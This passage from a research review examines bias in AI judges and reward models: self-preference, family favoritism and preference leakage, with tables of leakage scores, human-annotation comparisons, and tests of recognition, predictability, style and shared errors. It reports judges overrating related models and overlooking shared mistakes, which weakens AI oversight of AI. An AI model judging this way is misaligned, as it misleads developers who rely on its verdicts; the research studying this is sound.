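| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 18.4% | 25.4% | 18.1% |

When ties count as half wins, the six scores average about 13% on both tests. The higher Arena-Hard average, which Li and colleagues suggest is due to harder questions or different question types, therefore disappears. The correction also changes the paper's main figures, which average the two tests. The 23.6% reported for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini would be about 18%.

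The larger scores are probably not due to luck in the choice of questions. When the team resampled the 500 Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, the four scores for pairs that include Gemini were clearly above zero, while the two for GPT-4o and Llama were not. Three repetitions of the Mistral experiment gave similar scores. But these checks show only that the judges reliably disagree, which they would also do if they had different tastes.

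The wording of the judges' instructions matters more. Changing it raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 18.4% to 16.5%. Differences of a few points between experimental conditions therefore deserve little weight.

### Finding the biased judge

The PLS uses only two judges, but the experiment had a third for every pair of students. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Llama judge, which had taught neither student, gave the GPT-taught Mistral student a 49.5% win rate against the Gemini-taught one. GPT-4o's figure was 5.6 points higher and Gemini's was 12.7 points lower. With Llama as the reference, about two-thirds of the gap between the GPT-4o and Gemini judges comes from Gemini. The split is nearly the same for the Qwen students, at 5.4 and 13.1 points. But a single reference judge has its own biases, so it is less reliable than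 a panel.

Li and colleagues also had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers on 100 random AlpacaEval 2.0 questions, with the majority deciding each comparison. The annotators agreed with one another about 79% of the time. The table compares the win rate each judge gave its own student with the win rate the annotators gave that student on the same questions.

| Judge | Teacher of the rival student | Win rate for the judge's student, from the judge | From people | Difference in points |
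|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | 58.4% | 53.0% | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 67.8% | 62.0% | +5.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o | 59.8% | 47.0% | +12.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 64.0% | +18.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 27.9% | 38.0% | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 | 39.0% | 36.0% | +3.0 |

Gemini overrated its own student the most, GPT-4o did so moderately, and Llama showed no consistent favoritism. Compared with human judgments, GPT-4o was off by 5.4 points and Gemini by 12.8, almost exactly the split that the Llama judge gave on the full test. This match is partly luck, because the Llama judge's figure on these 100 questions alone was 49.4%, which would divide the gap about evenly.

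One hundred questions are also too few to measure small biases. If a judge and the annotators disagreed on 30 of the 100 comparisons, the difference between their win rates would have a margin of error of about ±11 points. Under that assumption, only Gemini's two differences exceed the margin, and the smaller one barely does. The human labels are fairly good evidence of leakage from Gemini, but only suggestive for GPT-4o.

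The human judgments are more useful for interpreting the near-zero scores of GPT-4o and Llama. A low score could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that both preferred the same one. People gave the GPT-taught student 62.0% against the Llama-taught one, while GPT-4o gave it 67.8% and Llama gave it 72.1%. Both judges seem to have overrated the same student, so their agreement is not evidence that either was fair.

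But this shared preference isn't leakage either, because the Gemini judge, which was related to neither teacher, favored the GPT-taught student even more, at 76.2%. The GPT-taught student probably wrote in a way that all three judges rated higher than people did.

An early version of the paper proposed a different explanation, that GPT-4o favors Llama's answers and Llama's students inherit the advantage. The human labels only partly support this. GPT-4o gave the Llama-taught student 10 points more than people did against Gemini's student, but 5.8 points less against GPT-4o's own student.

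Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet paired with each of the other three models. With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 11.8% for Gemini and Claude, 10.4% for GPT-4o and Claude, and −3.5% for Llama and Claude. With Qwen as the student, the scores were 14.8%, 11.7% and 0.9%, in the same order. For both students, the three pairs that include Gemini have the highest scores of all six, which fits the human labels. The two pairs without measurable leakage both include Llama, whose judges also showed little or no favoritism toward their own family in several of the studies of finished models.

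### Closeness of the tie and method of training

The team tested other relationships between judge and teacher, and other training methods, only on Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the pair that had produced the highest score for that student.

| Condition | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is the teacher, student imitates the teacher's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
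| Judge is from the teacher's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge is from another series of the same family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Judge is the teacher, student learns from its preferences | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Judge is the teacher, student sees four of its answers as examples | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

In the family conditions, only the judges changed. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with judges from the same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and then to 2.8% with judges from another series (the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). Li and colleagues attribute the second drop to differences in architecture and training data between the series.

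GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker models, which violates the definition's assumption of equal skill. If a judge decides a share r of its comparisons at random, the win rates it assigns move toward 50%, and the gap between two such judges is multiplied by 1 − r. To explain the whole drop from 8.9% to 2.8%, the older judges would have to decide about 70% of comparisons at random. That share seems high, but the Gemma judge in Awuni and colleagues' study was also very unreliable, so weak judgment could account for much of the drop. The evidence that a family tie causes less leakage than an identical model is stronger, because GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were capable judges.

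The training method made a similar difference. In the main experiment, students learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains a model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to produce the preferred one. To test DPO, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on human-written answers. Each teacher then chose between two answers to each UltraFeedback instruction, and the student trained on those choices. The average score was 5.2%.

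DPO is the closest of the tested methods to training with a reward model, because the teacher supplies preferences instead of text to copy. Its lower score suggests that students pick up less of what a judge favors from its choices than from its writing. But the score could also be lower because DPO changed the students less overall. Both students had the same first round of training on human answers, and if the second round left them more alike, the judges had less to disagree about. The paper does not report how different the two students' answers were.

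The students that saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, with no change to their weights, had a score of −2.7%. Rewording the judges' instructions can change a score by more than that, so there was no measurable leakage.

### How much teacher data it takes

Developers usually mix data from several sources. To imitate this, Li and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of each teacher's answers and filled the rest of the 30,000 examples with other material, which came from people in one version and from various language models in the other.

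The score rose with the share of the teacher's data in both versions and on both tests, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. One would expect this if students absorb a teacher's habits gradually. As the two students share more material, their answers become more alike and the judges have less room to disagree. The lowest share tested was 10%, or 3,000 answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when a teacher contributes only a few hundred examples to a large training set.

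### Smaller students have slightly higher scores

The first version of the paper concluded that larger students cause more leakage because Qwen 2.5 14B had higher scores than Mistral-7B, but those models differ in family as well as size. Li and colleagues then tested thirteen students of various sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 lines, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, and found the opposite.

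The Llama students show the trend most clearly, with average scores falling from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 24.5% at 3 billion and 23.4% at 8 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 line, the score was 31.1% at half a billion parameters, peaked at 35.4% at 3 billion and was 27.9% at 14 billion. The team suggests that small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the training data, such as formatting, and that the judges may be responding to these features.

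Student size has a modest effect. All thirteen scores lie between 23.4% and 35.4%, so using a larger student would not avoid the problem. The same two judges produced all the scores, so they are not independent confirmations of leakage. If Gemini and GPT-4o simply favor different kinds of answers, and their students' answers reflect those differences, every student model should produce a similar score.

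The effect also appears in Chinese. With Qwen3-8B as the student model, the average score was 32.1% in Chinese and 25.7% in English. The AlpacaEval score was lower in Chinese than in English, but the Arena-Hard score was much higher.

### Mathematics and programming

Leakage should matter less where a question has one correct answer, because a judge can rely on correctness instead of preference. The results by question type partly fit this. Mathematics had the lowest leakage score, 7.7%, while business, daily life and science were between 16% and 18%, and writing reached 21.0%.

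Programming had the highest score, 31.4%. Li and colleagues class it as subjective because a task can have many good solutions, but a program also either works or fails, so the result doesn't fit a simple contrast between objective and subjective questions. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that judges overlooked failures in their own code. The way Li and colleagues count ties may also have raised the score, if many of the programming questions come from Arena-Hard.

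The team also sorted the judges' written reasons by the quality they mentioned, such as clarity or creativity. Scores ranged from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness. Factuality scored 29.2%, slightly higher than clarity. The categories overlap because one verdict can mention several qualities, and it is hard to tell from such small differences what drives the bias.

The paper ends its discussion of these results by stating that leakage is more significant for "objective questions and dimensions". This contradicts the discussion's own heading and figures, so "objective" is probably a slip for "subjective".

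### Evidence from a public leaderboard

Li and colleagues trained each student in their experiments on a single teacher's answers. To see whether leakage affects real rankings, they compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. If the judge overrates students of GPT models, those students should rank higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Chatbot Arena.

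The test used the three sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on text from GPT models. On average, the Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Chatbot Arena. The GPT-4 model that served as the judge also ranked higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, by one place. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage substantially affects real leaderboards, possibly more than self-preference does.

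The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The comparison covers the 41 models on both lists, and the three Vicuna models rose by a total of four places. Some models will move between any two rankings, so a shift of one or two places means little unless most models shift by less, and the paper does not report the typical shift. The comparison with self-preference rests on one model that moved by one place.

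The two lists also use different questions, and Vicuna could have done better on AlpacaEval 2.0 for that reason alone. A more convincing test would compare many students of GPT models with unrelated models of similar quality. The team showed that exposure to leakage is common, since AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge and included models that had learned from GPT models. How much leakage changed their rankings is unknown.

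### Newer models

Li and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but its teachers and judges are from 2024, and some of its students, the Qwen3 models, are from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a replication with teachers and judges from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current models would produce similar scores.

The closest test with current models is the dental study by DeShong and colleagues, which found no sign that a Claude judge favored students of Claude. However, its design made leakage harder to find than in the main experiment. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was from the same family as the teacher but was not the same model, and in Li and colleagues' data, leakage scores were much lower for models from the same family than for identical models. The judges also never compared a student of Claude with a student of another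 teacher.

The test measured whether favoritism grew with the amount of Claude's data, so it would miss any that had already reached full strength after 1,000 examples. All the judges also received Claude's original response as a reference when they scored correctness and completeness. This could have led the GPT judge, too, to reward similarity to Claude, hiding a difference between the two judges on those measures.

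*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses a measure that would suit a replication better than the PLS. The measure is how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, minus the same figure for six unrelated judges. This gives a separate estimate for each judge and removes any preference that AI judges share, such as their apparent preference for the GPT-taught student. Most of the estimates are positive, but they cover only answers from the judge's own model or family, not answers from students of a related teacher.

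## What the judge responds to: familiar text, style and shared errors

In most of these experiments, the judge isn't told which model wrote each answer, so a related model's advantage has to come from something in its answers. Researchers have proposed that the judge recognizes its own writing, that it prefers text it finds predictable, that it has the same style preferences as the related model, or that it makes the same mistakes. More than one of these explanations can be true, and they are hard to test separately because they overlap. For example, a familiar style makes text both more predictable and easier to recognize.

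### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favor their own text because they recognize it as theirs. If so, judges that are better at identifying their own text should favor it more. The same idea could explain family favoritism and preference leakage only if judges also recognize text from other models in their family and models trained on their outputs, or mistake it for their own.

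Researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. They then gave each model its own summary and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the model had to choose the better summary and identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

Panickssery and colleagues next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised the models' accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. As a control, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These copies showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which the researchers take as evidence that the training itself did not create the link.

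That line could also appear without any recognition. All the training taught the models to answer "1" or "2" about a pair of summaries, and the quality question had the same form. A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question. Both of its scores would then equal the share of pairs in which its own summary is longer, which would put it on the line. The results for individual pairs are mixed on this point. On one of the two news collections, training on recognition brought GPT-3.5's answers to the two questions closer together (a rank correlation of 0.74, up from 0.41), but moved Llama 2's further apart (0.58, down from 0.73). Panickssery and colleagues claim only initial evidence for a causal link, and they did not use human grades to control for quality.

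Li and colleagues also tested whether recognition explains preference leakage. They showed each judge answers from the students and asked which came from a model trained on the judge's data. On pairs of answers, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time and Gemini 44.2%. Gemini had favored its own student more than any other judge did, so its low accuracy counts against recognition as the cause. Llama was right only 29.8% of the time, which is too far below 50% to look like guessing. It may have attributed whichever answer it thought better to its own student, since it also tended to prefer the other student's answers when judging.

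The answers did carry traces of their origin. Li and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort answers by which of the three teachers had taught the student. It was right 82.4% of the time on new answers, compared with 33% for guessing. Unlike BERT, the judges had no labeled examples to learn from, so their failure to identify the source when asked doesn't prove that they can't detect these traces. The traces could still affect their verdicts.

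### Telling the judge who the author is

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues told judges which work was their own instead of testing whether they could recognize it. The researchers also removed writing style as a factor by having the judges grade choices instead of prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as characters or events, from a ready-made set of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7.

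Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. After adjusting for each model's skill at selecting and each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores reduced it to almost zero. A further analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them showed no clear average effect but large differences between judges. Some judges may therefore still favor their own selections while others mark theirs down.

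In the second experiment, the team labeled each selection as "your own selection" or as that of "another language model". The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own. All ten judges showed this preference, and six of them both raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the other. The true author made no measurable difference, but it was unlikely to, because the team had paired selections that the judge had scored similarly without labels.

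Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect when they repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

A judge's verdict can therefore depend on who it is told wrote the answer. Whether judges form such a belief without a label is a separate question. In the medical study, revealing the models' real names slightly reduced self-preference. The label effects also don't explain family favoritism well. On these results, a judge that correctly identified a sibling model's answer as the work of "another language model" would give it a lower score. Recognition may contribute to self-preference, but it is a weak explanation for preference leakage, where judges favored student models they could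 not identify.

### Familiar text

Language models write by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same calculation measures how predictable someone else's text is to the model. If a judge gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69. The average of these, −0.92, is called the mean log-probability, and values closer to zero indicate more predictable text.

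Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale:

perplexity = e^−(mean log-probability).

Here the perplexity is about 2.5, as if the judge were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens at each step. If the answer had opened with a less expected token, one with a probability of 0.1, the mean log-probability would be −1.46 and the perplexity about 4.3.

If judges prefer familiar text, they should favor low-perplexity answers whoever wrote them. This would explain all three effects without the judge recognizing the author, because a model's own text is usually predictable to it, sibling models learn from much of the same data, and student models learn to write like their teachers.

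The explanation goes back to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), which first appeared in 2024. The paper compared AI judges' preferences with people's on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

The team then examined six open models for which they could calculate perplexity. Four favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For the first four, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, which suggests that predictability mattered more than authorship.

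It is less certain that this preference for predictable text explains self-preference. The team could not get perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. One of the four models that favored predictable text, oasst-pythia-12b, also found its own answers more predictable than other models' answers. Yet it slightly underrated itself, so something else must have outweighed predictability.

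Awuni and colleagues extended the test to families in 2026. For each comparison, they calculated how predictable the first 400 characters of both answers were to the judge. Text from the judge's family had a mean log-probability of −0.69, against −1.38 for text from other families. These values correspond to a probability of about 50% for a typical token from the judge's own family and about 25% for one from another family.

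They also estimated how much a family tie raises the odds that a judge supports an answer, controlling for candidate strength, answer length and other features. The family coefficient was 0.299 on the log-odds scale, or about 35% higher odds. When they added the difference in predictability between the two answers, the coefficient fell to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. An increase of one standard deviation in predictability raised the odds by about 15%.

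### Why the 61% drop is not a causal share

The coefficient fell by 61%, but as Awuni and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family favoritism. One reason is that in models of odds, adding a predictor can change the coefficients of other predictors even if it is unrelated to them.

Suppose a family tie triples a candidate's odds of winning on every question. Without the tie, the candidate would win 10% of the time on half of the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. The tie raises these figures to 25% and about 96%. The candidate's average chance of winning rises from 50% to about 61%, so an analysis that ignores the type of question would find that the tie multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. An analysis that accounts for the type of question would find a factor of 3, even though the tie has the same effect in both cases.

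In this example the extra predictor makes the family coefficient larger, whereas in Awuni and colleagues' data it became smaller. This quirk is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but it means the change between the two coefficients can't be read as a percentage of the effect.

The bigger worry is that a common cause could make answers both predictable to the judge and highly rated. Models in a family may have learned from the same data that answers should open with a short summary and continue with a list. A judge from that family would then find such answers predictable and rate them highly, but it might rate them just as highly if they were less predictable. Good answers may also be more predictable in general, in which case predictability partly reflects quality.

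Familiarity could also explain more of the favoritism than the drop in the family coefficient suggests, because the first 400 characters only roughly indicate how familiar a long answer is. A better measure might reduce the coefficient further. The data support the narrower claim that family favoritism and predictability largely occur together, and that some favoritism remains after accounting for this measure of predictability.

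Chae and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion from the absence of self-preference in their results. They argue that judges that favored familiar material would have favored their own story selections, because every model had recognizable habits. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time. But the selections all consisted of the same ready-made sentences in shuffled order, and a judge has little reason to find those sentences more predictable, token by token, just because it chose them. The absence of self-preference is roughly what we would expect if judges respond to predictable wording, so it is weak evidence against that explanation.

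### Style

Perplexity is a single number for a whole text, so it doesn't show which features the judge favors. An example from Wataoka and colleagues hints at what they might be. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer contained a clear mistake, and they differed mainly in manner.

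If style drives favoritism, removing it while keeping the content should reduce the favoritism. Li and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers before the judges evaluated them. One rewrite removed style, such as tone and sentence rhythm, another removed formatting, and a third changed the wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. The table gives the preference leakage score (PLS) for each pair of judges.

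| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Without style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Without formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Without distinctive wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style cut the leakage score by about half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. It barely changed the score for GPT-4o and Llama, which had little leakage to begin with. Surface features therefore seem to matter a good deal for GPT-4o and Gemini, and less for Llama and Gemini.

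The three rewrites must have removed some of the same features, so they did not isolate three separate causes. For GPT-4o and Gemini, they lowered the score by 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points, which adds up to more than the original 17.5. The overlap is probably because Qwen rewrote both students' answers each time, which made them more alike whatever it was told to remove. A useful control would be to have Qwen rewrite the answers without asking for any particular change. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from removing style and how much from passing all the answers through the same model.

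Li and colleagues also conclude that GPT judges respond more to style and Llama judges more to formatting, but the scores hardly support this. For Llama and Gemini, the PLS was 14.6% with style removed and 14.5% with formatting removed. A PLS also can't show which of the two judges changed.

Awuni and colleagues also tested whether style matters, using a general measure of how similar two texts are. Similarity did not predict which answer a judge supported. But the measure mostly captures broad meaning and tone, and could miss the lists, headings and hedging phrases that the rewriting test suggests are important.

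### Shared errors

A judge can also favor a related model because the two share errors, regardless of how the model writes. If both would give the same wrong answer to a question, the judge will mark the other model's answer as correct. This kind of favoritism should appear on questions with right and wrong answers, and should extend to any model that makes the same mistakes as the judge, whatever its family.

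Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this kind of similarity. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

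κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The result is the chance that they would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA averages this over all the questions. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, then

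expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and each gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65 questions (0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653). If they agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. If each model were right only half the time, expected agreement would be 0.33, and agreeing on 80 questions would give a κ of 0.70. A κ of zero means the models agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative κ means they agree less often.

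To test whether judges favor models similar to themselves, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect ability, because weaker models are less similar to a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, all nine correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen 2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%).

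The correlation was weaker for larger judges in two of the families. After controlling for accuracy, it fell from 0.60 to 0.42 between the smallest and largest Qwen judges, and from 0.65 to 0.45 between the two sizes of Llama 3.1. A judge that answers more questions correctly has fewer errors in common with other models. Chen and colleagues' finding that judges often prefer their own wrong answers in mathematics fits the same explanation.

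However, the test compares whole models, so it doesn't show that judges gave undeserved marks on the same questions they got wrong themselves. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also an imperfect guide to the quality of free-text answers. If models similar to a judge write better free-text answers than their multiple-choice results suggest, the analysis would count some of their real merit as favoritism. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To show a cause, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

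Shared errors are also unlikely to explain most preference leakage. Leakage was lowest in mathematics, where a mistaken belief should matter most, and high in writing, where there is often no right or wrong answer. Shared errors better explain why some judges overlook failures in code or accept false answers.

### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also examined how similarity changes with capability, using published results for 130 models on two difficult tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

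Comparing models across developers excludes similarity among one company's models, but not similarity among models from different companies that learned from the same teacher model. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and it also seemed to hold for Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture.

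These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to current ones. If the trend has continued, a judge from another developer would still not share a model family's style, but it would be less and less likely to catch that family's mistakes.

### Separating the explanations

Awuni and colleagues propose varying how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed. Keeping quality fixed is difficult because almost any rewrite could make an answer slightly better or worse.

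Using two judges from different families would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of quality. An unrelated model could write many versions of one answer, all with the same claims, length and layout. Researchers would then look for a version X that is more predictable to the first judge and a version Y that is more predictable to the second. If X is simply better, both judges should tend to prefer it, but if familiarity matters, each should lean toward the version it finds more predictable. Neither judge wrote either version, so recognition could affect the result only if a judge mistook one of them for its own. Shared errors could not favor either version, because both make the same claims.

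Style needs a separate test, because rewording a text to make it more predictable also changes its style. This test should compare two versions that are equally predictable to the judge but differ in layout, with one using the layout typical of the judge's model family. A preference for that version would mean that style matters beyond its effect on predictability.

To test whether a judge overlooks errors it shares, researchers could take two identical answers and add a different false statement to each. One would be a mistake the judge makes when it answers the question alone, and the other would be a mistake it doesn't make. The two statements would need to be about equally predictable, or familiarity could again explain why the judge accepted one of them.

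## How training passes preferences to the next model and the next judge

A model can acquire another model's preferences by starting from its weights or by training on its text, verdicts or scores. Developers often combine these methods. For example, a reward model may start as a copy of Llama and then learn from GPT-4o's preferences between answers that a dozen other models wrote, though usually only Llama appears in its name.

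### Starting weights

Developers usually build a reward model from a finished language model, so the reward model starts with any preferences the language model has.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor answers from their base model, the language model they started from. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had many reward models score them. Some were based on Llama, some on Qwen and some on Tulu 3, which Ai2 made by training the pretrained Llama 3.1 further. Because reward models score on different scales, the team used each one's scores to rank the eight answers to each prompt, then averaged the ranks.

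Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own base model's answers higher than the other reward models did. Like Awuni and colleagues' corrected lift, this comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, so a strong model's real advantage cancels out. The differences were statistically significant, but the paper describes the preference as slight.

The pattern remained when the team compared only reward models with the same training data, although the data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Ai2's Tulu preference data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork, another preference dataset, did. The Tulu data include answers written by an earlier version of Tulu, so these reward models were trained on its writing regardless of their base model.

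Some of the preference could be deserved, because reward models also inherit skills from their base models. Trained on the same combined data, a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B picked the correct math answer 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.7% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B. A Qwen-based reward model might recognize good math answers by Qwen that other reward models miss. However, the 977 prompts came from general chat, where math skill should matter less.

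Tulu and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 were built from the same pretrained model, yet reward models based on them had different preferences. Some of those preferences must therefore come from training after pretraining.

### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines which values a reward model inherits. It compares the scores that ten leading open-weight reward models, based on Llama 3 or Gemma 2, gave to possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

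The team used a dictionary from psychology to identify agency words, which concern individual goals (e.g. "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (e.g. "love" and "family"). Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing in the world. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

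These reward models came from different developers and differed in more than their base model, so the team also examined the base models directly. The chat version of Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher by probability than the chat version of Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pretrained versions showed the same difference, so it predates chat training.

To see how large this difference is among all the differences between the two models, Christian and colleagues used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model trains on a reward r while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. At the optimum, its probability for an answer y is

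new probability = old probability × e^(β r(y)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly the reward counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant,

r(y) = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability).

One can therefore take any two models and ask what reward would turn one into the other. The raw ratio is a poor guide, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. The team solved this by weighting the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

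½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

with p as Gemma's probability and q as Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 5% and Llama gives it 45%, the score is 0.25 × 2.20, or 0.55. If a junk token rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, the log ratio is 9.2, but the weighted score is almost zero.

Of the 85,517 tokens shared by the two models' vocabularies, "Freedom" had the highest score, which means it gains the most in going from Gemma to Llama. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The team repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to be larger for larger models.

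### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 preferences from Skywork, the gap between the two models' values was widest at the start. It narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing, and the models still had different values at the end.

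Using a larger collection, the team varied the number of preferences from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 preferences largely removed it. They then added a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B, which favored communion words even more than Gemma did, and about 100,000 preferences did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the base models. The experiment covers only one pair of values.

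Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values, so the result doesn't show that the difference would survive ordinary training on this much data. The team's own runs trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might remove more of the difference.

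None of these experiments measured family favoritism, because the reward models scored single words rather than answers by particular models. A link is plausible, though. If Llama models tend to write about freedom and Llama-based reward models give such answers higher scores, Llama's answers will benefit, but so will any other model's answers about freedom. The single-word results also may not hold for longer answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but full responses contain much more than a choice between two values.

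### Styles that reward models favor

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested longer text in *One Bias After Another*. If reward models simply favored the kind of text their base model tends to write, they should give higher scores to answers that are more predictable to that model. The team had five reward models score 4,800 answers by 24 language models to real users' prompts.

Ten language models then measured how predictable each answer was. Good or simple text may be predictable to every model, so the team subtracted the median of the other nine:

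style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other nine models.

If an answer has a value of −0.50 under Qwen and a median of −0.60 under the rest, its style score for Qwen is +0.10, so the text suits Qwen better than it suits the others. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes values comparable across models that split text differently.

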